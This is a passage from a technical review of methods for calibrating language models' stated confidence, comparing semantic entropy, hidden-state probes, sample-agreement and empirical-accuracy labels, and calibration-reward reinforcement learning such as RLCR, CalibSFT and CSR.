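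Refusals account for part of the mismatch. A model that outputs "I don't know" every time hedges as much as possible but has a semantic entropy of zero. Llama-3.1-8B refused 43% of the questions in PopQA, which includes many obscure facts, and its correlation was 0.05. But Mistral-7B refused only 15% of the same questions, and its correlation was still only 0.15.

Ji and colleagues found that a single direction in the hidden states controls hedging, much as Miao and Ungar found for numerical confidence. They added this direction in proportion to the gap between semantic entropy and hedging, so the model would sound less sure when its samples disagreed. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of questions with a confident wrong answer fell from 32.4% to 22.3% on average. Most of the change came from refusals, which rose from 19.1% to 27.9%, and correct answers fell by two points. The choice of direction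 matters, because on one dataset the hedging direction cut confident errors from 40.2% to 26.2%, while a random vector of the same size cut them to 35.2%.

The method needs semantic entropy, which normally requires repeated sampling. In 2024, Kossen and colleagues showed that semantic entropy probes can avoid this by predicting from a hidden state whether semantic entropy would be high or low. Ji and colleagues tested such a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, reading the hidden state before the model began its answer. They also trained probes for semantic entropy and hedging and combined the probes' predictions. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers.

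| Dataset | Semantic entropy from samples | Semantic entropy probe | Both quantities predicted by probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.792 | 0.669 | 0.735 |
| NQ-Open (Google queries) | 0.653 | 0.541 | 0.572 |
| PopQA | 0.712 | 0.702 | 0.748 |

The single probe came close to real sampling only on PopQA. Adding a prediction of hedging helped on all three datasets, which suggests that the hidden states contain useful information about errors beyond the expected disagreement. A semantic entropy probe also inherits the weaknesses of agreement labels, which don't detect errors that the model repeats across samples.

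### How much hidden knowledge is there?

A probe cannot succeed on Gekhman and colleagues' test for hidden knowledge by recognising only the type of question, because the test compares answers to the same question. Such a probe would give every candidate answer the same score, so it would never rank a correct answer above an incorrect one.

One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same code. These are some of the scores for Gemma-2-9B. The third column is the probability that the model says "True" when asked whether the answer is correct.

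| Answer | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW (wrong) | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group (wrong) | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |

The model usually answers BMW and never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples, but the probe ranks both right answers first. Sample agreement would give BMW high confidence, while the probe would give it very low confidence.

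The practical gain was smaller than the gap suggests. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among 1,000 samples, average accuracy was 23.7%, compared with 21.2% for the model's default answer and 22.0% for a majority vote. Accuracy reached 32.0% only when they added the right answer to the candidates whenever the model had failed to produce it. For all three models, asking the model whether an answer was true also ranked candidates better than the probability of generating them did. Asking a model to judge candidate answers can therefore reveal some knowledge that is missing from the answers it generates.

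Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) are more sceptical in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* They started from earlier work in which a probe separated true statements from false ones with an average accuracy of 83%. Many of the false statements came from swapping in random facts, such as the wrong atomic number for hydrogen. Servedio and colleagues wanted errors that a model would make itself, so they sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question and kept only the questions that the model got right about half the time. Because the right and wrong answers come from the same questions, the type of question gives a probe little help in telling them apart.

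On these answers, the probes' average accuracy was only 55% to 59%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The models, Llama 2 7B and OPT-6.7B, are old and small, and probes may do better on newer ones. The questions are also the hardest kind for this purpose, because the model is evenly split between right and wrong answers.

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Servedio and colleagues applied one threshold to every question, and a probe can fail that test even if it ranks the answers to each question correctly. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe in the Volvo example would mark all four answers as wrong despite ranking them perfectly. Gekhman and colleagues' measure has the opposite bias, because it includes many comparisons with wrong answers that the model rarely gives, and some of those comparisons are presumably easy. The stricter standard is the relevant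 one for stated confidence, because a confidence of 60% has to mean the same thing for every question, and a good ranking within each question doesn't ensure that.

### Reasoning before rating

A model might also express its uncertainty if it reasons before stating its confidence. Podolak and Verma tested this in *Read Your Own Mind* (2025), using the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-32B and 270 questions about facts and mathematics. They controlled how long the model reasoned by cutting it off or adding "Wait" to make it continue. The table compares stated confidence with semantic entropy from ten short answers.

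| Questions and method | Tokens per question | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, no reasoning | 16 | 51% | 0.66 |
| Facts, 200 tokens of reasoning | 223 | 53% | 0.84 |
| Facts, semantic entropy | 177 | 47% | 0.89 |
| Maths, no reasoning | 15 | 27% | 0.59 |
| Maths, 200 tokens of reasoning | 222 | 56% | 0.73 |
| Maths, semantic entropy | 241 | 25% | 0.86 |

The factual questions are the most informative, because reasoning greatly improved the confidence ratings there while hardly changing accuracy. The extra text seems to bring up alternative answers, much as repeated sampling does. This doesn't contradict Miao and Ungar's negative result, since DeepSeek rated its answer after reasoning and their model gave its rating first.

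Podolak and Verma go further and conclude that the model has no internal uncertainty signal that it can read directly. Their main evidence is that GPT-4o-mini, given only DeepSeek's reasoning, predicted errors almost as well as DeepSeek's own confidence did (an AUROC of 0.841 against 0.851). But the two scores had a rank correlation of only 0.57, and GPT-4o-mini may have used its own knowledge of the facts. More importantly, Podolak and Verma did not examine the hidden states. A model may fail to state a signal that a probe would find, and the 0.66 for facts without reasoning suggests that stated confidence still reflects a little of that signal.

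Reasoning could also help a student whose labels are out of date. If the student has recently learned a fact, its reasoning should contain fewer competing answers, so a confidence rating based on that reasoning can rise without new labels.

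## Is a probe of the hidden states a better training target than sample agreement?

A probe's estimate can also serve as a training label. A developer with access to a model's hidden states can score the model's answers with a probe, write the scores into the training text, and then discard the probe. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared probe labels with labels based on answer frequency and on empirical accuracy, keeping the rest of the training the same.

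They trained a probe for each of two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, on answers to about 10,000 graded TriviaQA questions. The probe reads the hidden state after the model has finished reasoning, just before it writes its answer, and predicts whether that answer will be right. They then sampled 20 answers to each of 15,000 TriviaQA questions, each with the model's stated confidence from 1 to 100, and scored every answer with the probe.

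Next they replaced the stated confidence, and any confidence the model mentioned while reasoning, with the probe's score. For example, Qwen named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture (it was Glasgow) and gave a confidence of 85. The probe's score was 66, so they changed both mentions of 85 to 66 and left the wrong answer and the hedged wording alone. A second language model checked that the wording still suited the new number, so that "definitely true" would not appear next to a confidence of 35. Finally, they fine-tuned the base version of each model on 10,000 of these texts, at most one per question.

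The other students learned from different labels. One was the answer's frequency among the samples, which equals sample agreement for the most common answer. Another was the question's empirical accuracy, which *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) also uses. A variant of the probe label gave every answer its question's average probe score. The table shows results on three sets of factual questions not used in the students' training.

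| Training label | Qwen ECE | Qwen AUROC | Ministral ECE | Ministral AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.542 | 0.715 | 0.634 | 0.636 |
| Answer frequency | 0.236 | 0.753 | 0.169 | 0.722 |
| Empirical accuracy | 0.227 | 0.747 | 0.251 | 0.734 |
| Probe score of the answer | 0.113 | 0.783 | 0.140 | 0.783 |
| Average probe score of the question | 0.099 | 0.785 | 0.089 | 0.789 |

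The probe labels gave the best results for both models, although for Ministral the ordinary probe label beat answer frequency by only 0.029 in ECE. Ministral also did better with answer frequency than with empirical accuracy, so using an answer key doesn't guarantee a better label. A Qwen student trained on the same kind of text with the original confidence left in had an ECE of 0.522, which shows that nearly all the improvement comes from the new confidence numbers.

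Answer frequency was at a disadvantage here because it is the only label that doesn't use an answer key, and because Xi and colleagues didn't correct it for overconfidence, although Hager and colleagues do. Empirical accuracy is therefore a fairer comparison for the probe.

The probe is mainly good at recognising which questions the model can answer. When ranking right answers above wrong ones for the same question, it had an AUROC of only 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral, compared with 0.637 and 0.669 for answer frequency. This may be why averaging the probe's scores over each question helped.

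Maths may be different. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B on several labels, though not on probe scores. Empirical accuracy gave an AUROC of 0.735 and answer frequency gave 0.577, but the model trained on answer frequency was given only correct responses and half as many training steps. The best label, at 0.797, was the average of the question's empirical accuracy and the correctness of the response (1 or 0). A finished solution probably contains more evidence of its own mistakes than a recalled fact does, so a model can learn more from a label specific to the response.

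In *Making LLMs Say What They Know*, Cacioli independently trained eight instruction-tuned models on probe scores. For those with 7 to 32 billion parameters, stated confidence recovered 91% to 115% of the probe's ability to separate right from wrong answers. At 70 billion parameters, the method closed 66% of the gap, but only with an extra training stage and when Cacioli read confidence from the token probabilities instead of the written number.

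### Do students inherit their labels' errors?

Xi and colleagues conclude that each student learns the errors in its training labels, and their broad evidence is good. They trained another Qwen student on the original model's stated confidence, then looked at the tenth of TriviaQA questions where that confidence was lowest. The original model's stated confidence averaged 68% on these questions, but only 14% of its answers were right. Average confidence was 76% for the student trained on the model's stated confidence, 37% for the student trained on answer frequency, and 30% for the student trained on the probe. The probe's own average was 19%.

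However, the paper's appendix contradicts its most specific example. On 134 of 1,000 TriviaQA test questions, the probe's score was far above the answer frequency. The original model was right 76.6% of the time on these questions, but the average answer frequency was 38.5%, so as a confidence label it was 38 points too low. The main text says that the student repeated this error, but according to the appendix, the student's confidence was 4 points above its own accuracy.

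In the first section's equation, the label error was −0.38 and the other two terms added up to +0.42. Most of that +0.42 must be learning error, because the student's accuracy differed little from the source's. The student was well calibrated on these questions because it failed to reproduce its label.

The appendix attributes the failure to noise in the label, which probably comes from differences in wording. Suppose all right answers to a question count as the same answer and make up a share p of the samples. Each then has a frequency of p, so the average frequency over all samples is at least p². The mean of p over the 134 questions is 0.766, so the average frequency across them should be at least 0.766² ≈ 0.59, but it is 0.385. Unless an unusual number of these questions had several right answers, the grouping must have separated many right answers that mean the same thing, perhaps "USA"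 and "United States of America".

A student can't predict from a question how many different wordings the samples will contain, so it seems to have learned something closer to the usual level of confidence for such questions. Students therefore inherit errors that follow a pattern they can recognise, such as general overconfidence, and can average out the others. If the training labels used the same grouping, as seems likely, the experiment also underestimates how well sample agreement would work if the samples were grouped properly by meaning.

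### Separating the ranking from the values

Ten-sample empirical accuracy is a much more accurate label than the average probe score, but the student trained on it was worse. Xi and colleagues compared both labels with the model's accuracy on a separate set of samples and removed the part of the error due to sampling noise in that set. For Qwen, the typical error was 0.077 for empirical accuracy and 0.187 for the average probe score.

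The two labels differ in how they rank the training answers and in the values they assign. The probe's values are less extreme. It scores 42% of Qwen's questions at 0.95 or above, compared with 58% for empirical accuracy. To test the two differences separately, Xi and colleagues trained two hybrid students. For one, they ranked the answers by empirical accuracy, then gave the top answer the highest probe score, the next answer the second highest, and so on. For the other, they kept the probe's ranking and used the values from empirical accuracy.

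| Ranking | Values | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, new datasets | AUROC, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical accuracy | Empirical accuracy | 0.096 | 0.228 | 0.745 |
| Empirical accuracy | Probe | 0.047 | 0.233 | 0.751 |
| Probe | Empirical accuracy | 0.075 | 0.145 | 0.759 |
| Probe | Probe | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |

The probe's values halved the ECE on TriviaQA but didn't help on new datasets. The probe's ranking alone closed about 70% of the ECE gap there. This suggests that correcting answer frequency on graded TriviaQA questions would have helped little on new datasets, since it changes the values but keeps the ranking.

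About 92% of the improvement in Brier score from the probe's ranking came from questions that the students almost never answered correctly, which made up 56% of the new datasets. On these, average confidence fell from 29% to 18%. But it fell by nearly as much, 11 to 12 points, on all questions with an accuracy below 65%, including a group that the students answered correctly half the time, where it fell from 58% to 46%. The best-known facts were the only ones where it hardly changed (from 92% to 90%).

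The gain on new datasets therefore seems to come partly from general caution about anything other than familiar facts. The small rise in AUROC, from 0.745 to 0.759, also suggests this. Such caution helps when overall accuracy is 28%, as it was here, but would help less on an easier test.

### Shuffled options and consistent errors

Xi and colleagues repeated the experiment on MMLU, where a model can be right by guessing. They shuffled the options for every training sample and asked each of 1,502 test questions four times, with the correct option in a different position each time. This version did not include answer-frequency labels. The table gives the results for Qwen, with MMLU-Pro as the new dataset. The last column is the standard deviation of stated confidence when only the order of the options changes.

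| Source of confidence | ECE, MMLU | ECE, MMLU-Pro | AUROC, MMLU | Change with order, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.085 | 0.127 | 0.729 | 0.018 |
| Student, empirical accuracy | 0.109 | 0.130 | 0.783 | 0.072 |
| Student, probe | 0.023 | 0.058 | 0.854 | 0.036 |

All the students were right on about 84% of MMLU questions. Training on empirical accuracy made calibration slightly worse than no training, although it improved the ranking. The original model's confidence barely changed with the order of the options, but only because it stated about 90% for almost every answer.

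None of the methods dealt with consistent errors, which sample agreement by definition cannot detect. The next table groups the questions by whether the model's most common answer stayed the same in all four orders. The accuracies vary a little because the groups differ for each model.

| Most common answer | Accuracy | Original model | Probe | Student, empirical accuracy | Student, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
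| Same in every order, right | 98–99% | 94% | 91% | 92% | 91% |
| Changes with the order | 42–45% | 85% | 57% | 51% | 62% |
| Same in every order, wrong | 4–7% | 89% | 67% | 65% | 69% |

Average confidence on the consistent errors ranged from 0.65 to 0.89, so reading hidden states doesn't remove the main weakness of agreement labels, at least with this linear probe. The probe's average score was 0.71 even on training questions that the model had never answered correctly, which put confident labels for these errors in the training texts. Empirical accuracy labels the errors correctly, at or near zero, but the model trained on those labels still wrote 65%. Li and colleagues found a similar gap between the labels and the trained model's confidence.

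### Why would the less accurate label train the better student?

Xi and colleagues propose that the probe's label is easier to learn. The probe computes its score from the hidden state, and a student of the same family should have similar information. Empirical accuracy also varies for reasons that the hidden state doesn't reflect. A student can only memorise this variation question by question, which doesn't help it with new questions.

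To test this, they asked the students 1,000 of their own training questions. The correlation between stated confidence and the labels was 0.858 for the empirical-accuracy student, 0.903 for the student with the probe's ranking but the empirical-accuracy values, and 0.920 for the full probe student. On the 104 questions that the source had almost never answered correctly, the empirical-accuracy student's stated confidence differed from its label by 27 points on average, and the probe student's by 14.

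These results support the claim that probe labels are easier to fit. They don't show memorisation, since a student that had memorised its labels would have reproduced them on the training questions. A label that is hard to fit isn't necessarily harmful, because the answer-frequency student did well on the 134 questions where it ignored its label.

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) made a similar argument for sample disagreement in *Semantic Entropy Probes*. They reasoned that semantic entropy should be easier to read from a model's hidden states than truthfulness, because semantic entropy is a property of the model and truthfulness depends on the outside world. Probes trained on semantic entropy did transfer to new tasks better than probes trained on accuracy. By this reasoning, agreement should be easier to learn than empirical accuracy. The results for Ministral fit that prediction, while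 for Qwen the two labels were about equal.

No one has yet run the comparison that would settle this question. Xi and colleagues' probe learned from right and wrong answers and gives similar scores to similar hidden states, so its label is in effect a smoothed version of correctness. One could smooth agreement in the same way, without an answer key, by training a probe to predict it and using the probe's scores as labels. Comparing the two kinds of label would show whether the benefit comes from the hidden state or from a label based on correctness.

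The way students learn to write numbers offers a more specific explanation for part of the puzzle. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises cross-entropy, which rewards a student for reproducing the labels in the right proportions. Suppose a student can't distinguish two equally common kinds of question, one that the source always got right and one that it always got wrong. The empirical accuracy labels are 100% and 0%. The student minimises its loss by writing each number half of the time, at random, which gives it an ECE of 0.5. A probe that can't tell the questions apart either would label them all 50%. These labels are much less accurate than the empirical ones, but a student that learns them is perfectly calibrated.

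The MMLU results match this account. When Qwen's students answered the same prompt repeatedly, the standard deviation of their stated confidence was 0.198 after training on empirical accuracy and 0.088 after training on probe scores. In the table of consistent and inconsistent answers, the empirical-accuracy student's average confidence was closer to the truth than the probe-score student's in all three groups, but its individual statements were poorly calibrated because they scattered widely around that average. Scatter can't explain all of the miscalibration, because on the new factual datasets this student's average confidence was also too high on questions that it almost never got right.

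If scatter is a large part of the problem, a different training loss should help. *ConfTuner* (2025) provides one. It takes the probability q(c) that the model would write each possible confidence c, and minimises the tokenized Brier score,

Σ q(c) · (c − z)²,

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For answers that are right with probability p, the expected cost of writing c is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c², which is lowest at c = p. In the example above, the student would do best to write 50% every time.

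Xi and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way on its own TriviaQA answers, marked only right or wrong. On the new datasets it had an ECE of 0.125 and an AUROC of 0.815, the highest AUROC of any method they tested. Their probe method, starting from the same reasoning model, had an ECE of 0.135 and an AUROC of 0.774. Unsmoothed labels can therefore train a good student without a probe, given a suitable loss. This was a single run that trained a small adapter instead of the whole model, so the two methods are best regarded as roughly equal.

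*ConfTuner* adjusts only the final confidence number. In 28% of the responses that also mentioned a confidence during the reasoning, that earlier number differed from the final one by more than 20 points. In one response, the reasoning gave "around 60%" but the final number was 20. The probe student was trained on texts in which the two numbers matched, and they differed by more than 20 points in only 0.1% of its responses that mentioned both.

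Xi and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with a reward for calibrated confidence. After 437 steps, the model's average stated confidence was still 91% to 93%. Wang and colleagues give a likely reason. The size of the update for each confidence value is proportional to the chance that the model writes that value, so if the model hardly ever writes 30%, the reward can do little to make 30% more common.

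### Labels from one checkpoint, a student from another

A probe score in a training text can go out of date, just as a sample count can. Xi and colleagues' experiment has a mild form of this problem, because the labels came from the reasoning models while some of the students started from the base models. Other students started from the reasoning models.

| Model and starting point | Accuracy, TriviaQA | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, new datasets |
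|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, base | 74.9% | 0.024 | 0.113 |
| Qwen, reasoning | 72.9% | 0.031 | 0.135 |
| Ministral, base | 69.3% | 0.029 | 0.140 |
| Ministral, reasoning | 64.4% | 0.064 | 0.142 |

Starting from a different checkpoint did not harm calibration, and it seems to have slightly improved Qwen's. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who must use labels from a related version of a model.

But the students knew almost the same things as the source. Xi and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 1,000 TriviaQA questions from each model and recorded whether the right answer came up in the reasoning always, sometimes or never. Between the reasoning version of Qwen and the student that started from the base model, 889 questions stayed in the same category, and only one went from always to never. For Ministral, 798 stayed and one went from always to never. The students were more accurate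 than the source by 2.4 points for Qwen and 3.6 for Ministral, so even copying every old label would have added little error on average.

Averages over all questions would also hide a failure on the few where recall changed. Qwen's student always recalled the right answer to 51 questions where the source had recalled it only sometimes. Comparing the student's confidence on those 51 with their old labels would better test whether its confidence follows its own knowledge.

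The order of training also differs from the usual case. These students learned their confidence and how to answer in the same run, on the new checkpoint, and had no further training. The result therefore applies to slightly mismatched labels, not to confidence that a model learned before its knowledge changed.

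## How can one test for out-of-date confidence and correct it?

A developer who has kept the source checkpoint can run the missing experiment. The test questions should not appear in either the confidence training or the later training. Some should cover facts from the later training in new wording, since the model's knowledge changed most there. The others should cover many subjects, because fine-tuning can make a model forget facts far from the fine-tuning topic.

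The developer samples the source and the student on every question with the same prompt and temperature, groups the answers by meaning, and measures how much each model's answers agree with one another. The student then answers every question once more and states its confidence. The developer also records which answer that confidence refers to, because the source's label may describe a different answer.

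With an answer key, one can sort the questions into learned (the student is right much more often than the source), forgotten (much less often) and unchanged. Without a key, one can only sort them by how much the sampled answers agree, and agreement may rise just because the student gives the same wrong answer more often.

To see which agreement the confidence follows, take changed and unchanged questions on which the source had the same agreement, and compute

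F = (c_changed − c_unchanged) / (a_changed − a_unchanged),

where c is the student's average stated confidence and a is its average current agreement. F is near 1 if confidence follows the current agreement and near 0 if it repeats the old labels. A student that has become more confident about everything also gets 0, because the general rise cancels out. With accuracy in place of agreement, the same ratio tests whether confidence follows what the student gets right.

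### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Later training has changed what a student model knows about 80 of 1,000 questions, but the student still states its old confidence labels. It always gives its most common answer, and accuracy is the share of these answers that are right.

| Group | Questions | Source agreement | Student agreement | Student accuracy | Stated confidence |
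|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known before and after | 560 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 95% | 90% |
| Forgotten | 40 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 20% | 90% |
| Unknown before and after | 360 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 25% | 30% |
| Learned | 40 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 90% | 30% |

Of the 600 answers with a confidence of 90%, 532 + 8 = 540 are right, exactly 90%. Of the 400 with a confidence of 30%, 90 + 36 = 126 are right, or 31.5%. The ECE is therefore 0.4 × 0.015 = 0.006, which is nearly perfect. Yet the student is 70 points overconfident on the facts it has forgotten, which the ECE misses because slight underconfidence on the many well-known facts offsets it.

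The problem shows up in F, which is (0.9 − 0.9) / (0.3 − 0.9) = 0 because the known and forgotten groups had the same source agreement.

Suppose a second student states its current agreement, so it writes 30% for forgotten facts and 90% for learned ones. Its F is 1, its AUROC is 0.88 compared with the first student's 0.82, and its Brier score is 0.107 compared with 0.140. But its ECE is 0.050, about eight times the first student's, so a developer who chose between the two by ECE would pick the first student, whose confidence is out of date.

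### How many samples?

If a model gives an answer with probability p, that answer's share among n samples has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At p = 0.5, this is about 0.16 for 10 samples, 0.07 for 50 and 0.05 for 100. The difference between two models' shares has a standard error √2 times as large, or about 0.22 with 10 samples from each.

Ten samples are therefore too few to sort individual questions. Suppose one counts a question as changed when the two models' shares differ by at least 0.5. If both models' true share is 0.5, about 4% of questions will meet this threshold by chance. Among 900 such questions, that makes 37 false changes, nearly half as many as the 80 real ones in the example. With 50 samples from each model, even a difference of 0.2 is two standard errors.

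Selecting the questions that look forgotten causes a further error. These questions are more likely than others to have had a lucky batch of samples from the source or an unlucky one from the student, so their apparent change tends to be too large. Using one set of samples to select the questions and another to measure the change corrects this. It can also save money by reducing the number of answers needed. Screening 1,000 questions with 10 samples per model and then drawing 50 new samples per model on 120 candidates takes 32,000 answers in total, whereas drawing 50 samples per model on every question would take 100,000.

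Group averages need far fewer samples per question. For 40 questions with 10 samples each, the standard error of the average is at most 0.025. If the developer knows in advance which facts the later training taught, they don't need to sort the questions by agreement, and even two samples per question may suffice if there are enough questions.

### Controls

The facts a model learned in later training may have been easier than the ones it didn't learn. The best safeguard is to list facts and choose at random which ones the later training will teach. Any difference in confidence between taught and untaught facts must then come from the teaching or from chance.

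A second student can train on the same answers with the confidence labels shuffled among the questions, as Cacioli's control model did, and then go through the same later training. If its F is also high, the labels did not create the link between confidence and current knowledge. A third student can train on labels from another model's samples, which describe how hard a question is for models in general but not what this model knows. If F is lower for this student than for the first, labels from the model's own samples helped the first student use its own state.

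Rewording questions can show whether a model's confidence depends on what it knows or on familiar wording. If confidence rises on a taught fact only when the question keeps its original wording, or rises on untaught facts asked in the same wording, then it depends on the wording. This is a real risk, since Fu and colleagues found that putting a few related words before a question raised their model's confidence much more than its accuracy.

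### Training confidence last

The simplest remedy is to finish all other training, sample the resulting model's answers, and train its confidence on labels from those samples. Fu and colleagues' adapter kept its AUROC at about 0.80 when they retrained it after each update, which is direct evidence that this can work. The main drawback is the amount of sampling. Hager and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of 20,000 questions, or two million in total, and every further update requires a new set. A developer who uses probe labels must also refit the probe. Confidence training can itself change a model's answers, so a smaller sample from the finished model is a sensible last check.

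Correcting the student's stated confidence takes less compute than retraining the student. Zollo and colleagues' method can make this correction without an answer key, by fitting a score to how often pairs of answers agree. Applied directly to token probabilities, it cut the average ECE from 0.197 to 0.069 and left AUROC at about 0.65. The method accepts any score, but they did not test it on confidence that a model was trained to state.

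Such a correction would fix a general rise in confidence, but in the worked example it would change 90% to 86% for forgotten and well-known facts alike. The questions used to fit it also have to resemble those the student will face. When Zollo and colleagues fitted the correction on one set of maths problems and tested it on another, the ECE was 0.140, worse than the 0.101 for the uncorrected probabilities.

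### Refreshing the labels in rounds

In *EPICAR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) train a model in three rounds. In each round, they sample the current model's solutions to competition maths problems and grade them. They then fine-tune the model on the correct solutions and, in the same run, on judging all of its solutions with a "yes" or a "no". The labels are grades of solutions sampled at the start of the round, so they are never more than one round old. Confidence is the probability of "yes" relative to "no".

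| Model | Accuracy before → after | ECE before → after | AUROC before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 3.3% → 3.3% | 0.841 → 0.871 | 0.525 → 0.573 |
| Llama-3-3B | 7.6% → 8.6% | 0.376 → 0.108 | 0.555 → 0.568 |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.3% → 14.4% | 0.496 → 0.415 | 0.544 → 0.595 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 41.4% → 42.3% | 0.101 → 0.297 | 0.408 → 0.637 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 40.7% → 43.5% | 0.093 → 0.137 | 0.676 → 0.835 |
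| Qwen-3-8B | 45.9% → 49.8% | 0.196 → 0.131 | 0.727 → 0.797 |

The ranking improved in all six models, but ECE improved in only three. Llama-3-3B's ECE dropped a lot, but its final Brier score was 0.097, worse than the 0.078 it would have scored by stating 8.6% every time. The Qwen-3-8B result is better evidence. On GSM8K, though, that model's ECE rose from 0.215 to 0.364. It got 89% of the problems right, so it must have been mostly underconfident on this easier test. Yeom and colleagues note that their training teaches a model to tell right solutions from wrong ones without directly matching the probabilities to accuracy. Accuracy also changed by less than four points on the training task, so this is a mild test of whether confidence keeps up with changes in accuracy.

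### Rewarding calibrated confidence during RL

Reinforcement learning can update knowledge and confidence together. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduce reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, answers, analyses its uncertainty and writes a confidence q. Its reward is

R = z − (q − z)²,

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99 and a wrong one earns −0.81.

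If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². This is highest when q = p, where it equals p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² grows with p, the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right. A logarithmic penalty lacks this property. Under it, an answer that is certainly wrong, stated with 0% confidence, earns 0, while an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so the model would earn more by giving the wrong answer.

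RLCR stores no labels that could go out of date, because each z comes from an attempt by the current model. If accuracy on some questions rises from 0.5 to 0.9 during training, the best confidence for those questions rises with it. Damani and colleagues suggest that constantly adjusting might also make the learned confidence more robust, but they did not test this.

The base version of Qwen2.5-7B was trained on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, with some of the relevant paragraphs removed to create uncertainty. The comparison includes a second language model trained to judge the finished RLVR model's answers, which is one way to train confidence last.

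| Method | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Six other datasets, ECE | Six other datasets, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR, then a separate judge | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR raised accuracy on HotpotQA from 39.7% to 62.1%, almost as much as RLVR did (63.0%). Its low final ECE shows that average confidence matched the finished model rather than the much weaker model it started from. The results do not show whether confidence tracked these changes on individual questions. In maths, RLCR lost its advantage over the separate judge. Both had an ECE of 0.10, and the judge ranked answers better (0.78 against 0.67).

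RLCR requires only modest extra computation for a developer already running RLVR, because it uses the same graded attempts. Writing out the analysis lengthens a response from about 92 to 249 tokens. Without the analysis, the trained model uses 113 tokens and has an ECE of 0.09 on HotpotQA. But RLCR doesn't protect against the effects of a later training stage that uses another objective.

### Fine-tuning before the reward

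A reward has little effect on confidence levels that a model rarely states. Wang and colleagues found that three reasoning models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. If each attempt at a question has a 5% chance of producing such a low confidence, only about a third of sets of eight attempts will include one or more. After RLCR, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39 points lower on one set of maths problems than on another, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

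Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 responses to each of 36,915 maths problems, about 1.85 million in all. They labelled each response with a mix of empirical accuracy and the response's own correctness, the label that had ranked answers best in their comparison. Since 61% of these labels were exactly 0 or 1, they drew 349 examples for each of 100 confidence values. The student learns to write confidence after both right and wrong responses, but learns reasoning only from right ones.

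They then applied five reinforcement learning methods that reward calibrated confidence. Four of them, including RLCR, train answers and confidence together. The fifth, ReDoubt, starts from a finished RLVR model and tunes only its confidence. Each cell gives the figure for the method alone, then the figure for the method applied after CalibSFT.

| Method | ECE, maths | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
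|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.145 → 0.086 | 0.312 → 0.182 | 0.694 → 0.713 |
| CoCA | 0.200 → 0.185 | 0.241 → 0.189 | 0.668 → 0.712 |
| DCPO | 0.122 → 0.104 | 0.324 → 0.173 | 0.681 → 0.728 |
| C3RL | 0.281 → 0.144 | 0.480 → 0.174 | 0.622 → 0.630 |
| ReDoubt (confidence last) | 0.169 → 0.143 | 0.240 → 0.189 | 0.699 → 0.739 |

RLVR with no confidence reward had an ECE of 0.315 in maths and 0.515 on other subjects, so all five methods helped even without CalibSFT. Training confidence last was about as good as training it together with the answers. ReDoubt was slightly worse than RLCR in maths and better on other subjects. These methods all score confidence against the current model's answers, which seems to matter more than the order of training.

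CalibSFT trains the model on confidence labels before reinforcement learning, so the labels are out of date by the time reinforcement learning ends. During RLCR, maths accuracy rose from 58.5% to 67.2%, yet calibration also improved, with ECE falling from 0.142 to 0.086. Old labels can therefore be a good starting point if later training keeps correcting the confidence. The main comparison does not include CalibSFT followed by a reward for correctness alone, so it does not show what happens to the learned confidence without that correction.

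### Rewarding agreement only on right answers

Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR), the method of *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, makes agreement itself a better measure of correctness. For each attempt, let z be its correctness and p the share of the other attempts that agree with it. CSR adds the second term below to the usual reward:

R = z + λ · [z · p + (1 − z)(1 − p)].

The weight λ rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training. Suppose λ = 1 and a model, asked eight times to name the capital of Australia, says Sydney five times and Canberra three times. Each Canberra answer agrees with two of the other seven and earns 1 + 2/7 ≈ 1.29, while each Sydney answer agrees with four and earns 1 − 4/7 ≈ 0.43. If the five wrong answers had all been different, each would have earned 1, so the reward discourages the shared mistakes that agreement labels cannot be used to detect.

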